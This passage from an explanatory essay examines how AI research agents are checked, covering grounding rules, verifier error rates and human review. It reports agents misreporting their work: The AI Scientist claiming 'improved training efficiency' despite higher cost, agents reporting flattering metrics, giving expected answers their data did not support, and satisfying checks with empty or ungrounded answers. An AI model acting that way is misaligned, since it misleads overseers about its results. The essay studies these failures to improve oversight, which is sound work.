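| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.9% | 0.7% | 79.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6% | 4.4% | 79.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 14.2% | 5.5% | 79.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24.2% | 11.2% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.6% | 30.4% | 47.3% |

Every model except Llama-3.1-8B skipped the required call more often than it ignored the result. A formal check can easily detect a skipped call because the call is missing from the trace.

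Models ignored tool results more often in some fields than in others. Without the two Llama models, the median rate was 12.2 percent in finance and 0.7 percent in cybersecurity, as measured by a software classifier stricter than the combined labels in the table. Soni suggests that remembered share prices and similar figures compete with the tool's values. A grounding rule would catch many of these errors, because the remembered figure doesn't appear in any tool result. But each task needed only one tool call, and a research agent has many more results to keep track of.

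A grounding rule doesn't catch a wrong conclusion drawn from correct numbers. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) describes a test that reversed the evidence behind science questions so that it supported a different answer. Agents changed their answer accordingly in only 61 percent of runs, and in 30 percent they kept the original one. When the researchers removed the evidence, Claude agents still earned 77 percent of the benchmark's credit. Some agents reported that the data didn't support an answer and then gave the expected answer anyway.

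Ríos-García and colleagues found that in 82 percent of traces from routine scientific workflows, agents ignored evidence they had gathered. The figure was 60 percent for tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses. Routine workflows are the easiest to put into a fixed plan, but the plan can't make an agent take account of what it finds. Some of the evidence ignored in these workflows may not have mattered, though.

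### Rules that an empty answer satisfies

A rule like "every reported number appears in a tool result" holds automatically when the agent reports no numbers. In the small experiment, an agent could load the data, stop, and report that it reached no conclusion. It would satisfy the grounding, held-out and same-inputs rules because it never trained or scored anything and reported no numbers.

Elkoussy and Perez encountered this when they tested their grounding rule. They had Claude Opus 4.7 write ten questions about each of 16 open-source Python projects, all asking which file defines a particular function or class. Three models answered the questions with two tools, one for listing a folder's contents and one for reading a file. An answer counted as grounded only if every file path, function name and other identifier in it appeared in the files the agent had read.

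Each model worked under two prompts. The default prompt simply asked for an answer. The strict prompt told the agent to use only what it had read, and to refuse if it couldn't find the answer that way. Two runs per question and setting produced 1,917 valid traces:

| Model and prompt | Correct, grounded | Correct, not grounded | Incorrect, grounded | Incorrect, not grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
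| Qwen3.5-9B, default | 3.4% | 7.5% | 48.4% | 40.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, strict | 4.1% | 3.8% | 50.6% | 41.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B, default | 0.0% | 48.8% | 1.6% | 49.7% |
| Gemma-4-31B, strict | 3.4% | 44.7% | 9.7% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, default | 0.0% | 49.7% | 0.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, strict | 0.3% | 59.4% | 3.4% | 36.9% |

With the default prompt, the two larger models were right about half the time, but none of their correct answers was grounded. The strict prompt raised the share of grounded traces, mostly through refusals. Refusals made up 91.7 percent of Qwen3.5-397B's grounded traces under that prompt (about 11 of 12) and 71.4 percent of Gemma's (about 30 of 42). They count as grounded because they contain no identifiers, but they also count as incorrect.

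The strict prompt led Qwen3.5-397B to read about seven more files per run and answer 10 percentage points more questions correctly, but nearly all of those correct answers still failed the grounding rule.

Elkoussy and Perez suspect that the larger models often answered from memory. This is plausible, but an answer can be ungrounded for other reasons. Many agents listed the folders and picked a likely file without opening it. A long answer also fails if it contains one unsupported name. In one run, an answer failed under this rule even though 53 of its 76 items were grounded.

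The evidence on popular projects doesn't support the memory explanation either. In the paper's main text, accuracy falls from 52 to 24 percent as projects become less popular, as it would if the model had memorized well-known code. The detailed results in the appendix show the opposite, with 52 percent for the least popular projects and 24 percent for the most popular. Popular projects tend to be larger, so finding the right file in them may be harder.

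About half of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were grounded but wrong, and few of these were refusals. The model would read a file, fail to find the function it was looking for, and give that file's path as the answer anyway. The grounding rule accepted the path because it appeared in the trace. Such a rule checks only that an item came from a tool, so it misses paths that are real but don't answer the question.

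As a comparison, Elkoussy and Perez had DeepSeek-V4-Pro judge whether each trace supported the answer. The judge and the rule agreed on 77.6 percent of traces, which sounds respectable, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.09, barely better than chance. The main reason is that both rejected most answers. The rule accepted 20.9 percent and the judge 6.4 percent, so two unrelated checkers with those rates would agree on

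$$0.209 \times 0.064 + 0.791 \times 0.936 \approx 75.4\%$$

of traces. Kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the two checkers actually fill:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.776 - 0.754}{1 - 0.754} \approx 0.09$$

The other reason is that Qwen3.5-9B tended to cite whatever file it had read. Those citations satisfied the rule, but the judge often rejected them. On that model's traces, the rule and the judge agreed only about half the time.

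Elkoussy and Perez conclude that passing the rule is necessary but not sufficient for the judge to accept a trace, but their figures don't fit this. Agreement of 77.6 percent implies that the rule and the judge both accepted only about 2.5 percent of traces, so the rule must have rejected roughly six in ten of the traces the judge accepted. The judge could count a folder listing as evidence but the rule couldn't, which may explain many of these cases.

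Requiring the trace to contain a scoring call and the report to contain a result can prevent empty compliance, but it pushes an agent to invent a result when the task is impossible. Counting refusals separately, as Dip and colleagues do, is safer. If a quarter of the calls were faulty, agents with SilentGuard would answer 67 percent of tasks and get 3.3 percent of those answers wrong. Without it, they would answer 90 percent and get 24.6 percent of those wrong. A laboratory that knows both the answer rate and the error rate can decide how many refusals to accept.

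### Plans that test the wrong thing

An agent can also carry out a plan perfectly and still not answer the question. Suppose the small experiment is meant to find a model that works on new patients, but the held-out file contains more records from the patients in the training data. The agent completes all five steps and breaks none of the three rules, but the scores are weak evidence of how well the model works on new patients.

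Rasheed and colleagues describe a case of what they call objective drift in The AI Scientist, which was meant to reduce the computing cost of training while maintaining accuracy. In the original evaluation, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), the system started from a seed idea about adaptive learning rates, with lower energy use as an explicit aim. The agent implemented a new training schedule and measured both accuracy and cost. Accuracy went up, but the new schedule needed 23 percent more arithmetic operations and 18 percent more time. The agent nevertheless claimed "improved training efficiency" in its paper and used accuracy as the main evidence.

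The reviewing agent didn't object because it checked whether the methods matched the results, and they did. Rasheed and colleagues call the underlying problem metric misalignment, meaning that nothing linked the aim of lower cost to the metric that decided success. A debate between several reviewers wouldn't help if they all accepted accuracy as the metric.

Software could have caught this error. The agent had recorded the cost, so an experiment contract could have required the new schedule to cost less than the old one and lose at most one point of accuracy. It's harder to write a rule that checks whether a metric represents the aim. No rule about costs would reveal that the held-out patients aren't new, or that a test is so easy that it can't distinguish two methods, as in WM-1. An experiment's scale can also matter, since some of Yu and colleagues' small reproductions reversed the original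 paper's conclusion.

Language models can find some of these faults if they have the right evidence. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested a classifier for metric misuse, where an agent reports the metrics that make its results look good instead of those that fit its aim. Given only the agent's paper, the classifier was right 49 percent of the time, no better than chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 73.5 percent of the time, catching 76 percent of the misuse but also wrongly flagging 29 percent of the sound work.

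### Checkers that make mistakes

When nobody can write a formal rule, developers often use a language model as the checker, and it can be wrong. In Nguyen's VerAct experiments, models that checked their own actions confused times and sums. Judging whether an agent has succeeded at a whole task is even harder.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies this for agents that operate websites, for example to buy a product or book a restaurant. It compares three verifiers with human judgements of 140 runs labelled in-house and 106 labelled by outside annotators. Each cell of the table gives the number for the in-house set first, then the number for the outside set.

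| Verifier | Underlying model | Failures it accepted | Successes it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

With a stronger model, the two older verifiers accepted fewer failures but rejected more successes. Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier accepted far fewer failures with the same model, but it still rejected almost a third of the successes. On the outside set, it agreed with people (a kappa of 0.58) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.53 to 0.57).

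Much of the improvement came from having the Universal Verifier write its criteria from the task alone, before it receives any record of the run. Rosset and colleagues found that a model that writes and applies criteria in one step tends to fit them to what the agent did and to add requirements the user never stated. The verifier then picks the screenshots most relevant to each criterion and scores how well the agent worked separately from whether the user got what they wanted.

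This design took a human expert three weeks and 32 experiments. Claude Code, starting without the expert's prompts, reached about 70 percent of the expert's result in roughly a day. It made cautious changes and missed the most valuable structural ones, although it improved on the expert's finished version. People may therefore still need to decide what makes a good check.

Even a low rate of accepted failures can be a problem when most runs fail. Suppose 20 of 100 runs succeed. At its rates on the outside set, the Universal Verifier would accept about 14 of the 20 successes and about 6 of the 80 failures, so about 30% of the runs it accepted would be failures. Research runs may be harder to judge than purchases, because a screenshot can't show whether an experiment was sound.

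### When partial checks make review easier

Supporters of formal checks can reply that the checks don't have to catch every error, as long as they leave people less to review. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents' recorded reasoning is usually too long for human review. In the small experiment, software can confirm the row count, the seeds, the order of the calls and the source of every number, so a person can concentrate on the modified code, the choice of test data and the conclusion.

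Software checking works only if people can safely skip what the software has checked. An exact check can make that safe for the faults it is able to detect. SilentGuard never released a wrong count when its count test detected one of the six new kinds of fault. All of its wrong answers came from faults that the test couldn't detect.

A misleading label can make review worse. Dip and colleagues also tested a version that automatically repaired failed counts by recounting in another way. It returned 79 correct counts, compared with SilentGuard's 41, but it also labelled 49 wrong repairs "verified". A reviewer who trusted the label would have skipped those errors. A check should therefore report what it tested, such as "both models received the same file", rather than call the experiment verified.

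Explanations also help people notice errors. When the outside annotators read the Universal Verifier's verdicts and reasons, they changed 16.6 percent of their judgements about success. Nearly all of these changes were from success to failure, after the annotators read about a problem they had missed. Some may have simply deferred to the verifier, so the changes may not all have been right.

The time saved also depends on how long the remaining review takes. The evaluators who found The AI Scientist's false efficiency claim spent hours going through its code and logs, which Rasheed and colleagues compare to doing the research by hand. They propose measuring the minutes an expert needs to verify each claim. A list of passed checks saves little time if a reviewer still has to work out why the agent chose its metric.

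The benefit of human review depends heavily on which errors the reviewer looks for. The agent described earlier, whose checks cover half of its errors and repair 80 percent of those, completes 54 percent of 20-step runs. If a person reviews only what the checks already cover, and finds and repairs every remaining error there, success rises to 60 percent. If the person reviews what the checks don't cover, and finds and repairs half of those errors, the error rate falls to 1.75 percent per step and success rises to 70 percent.
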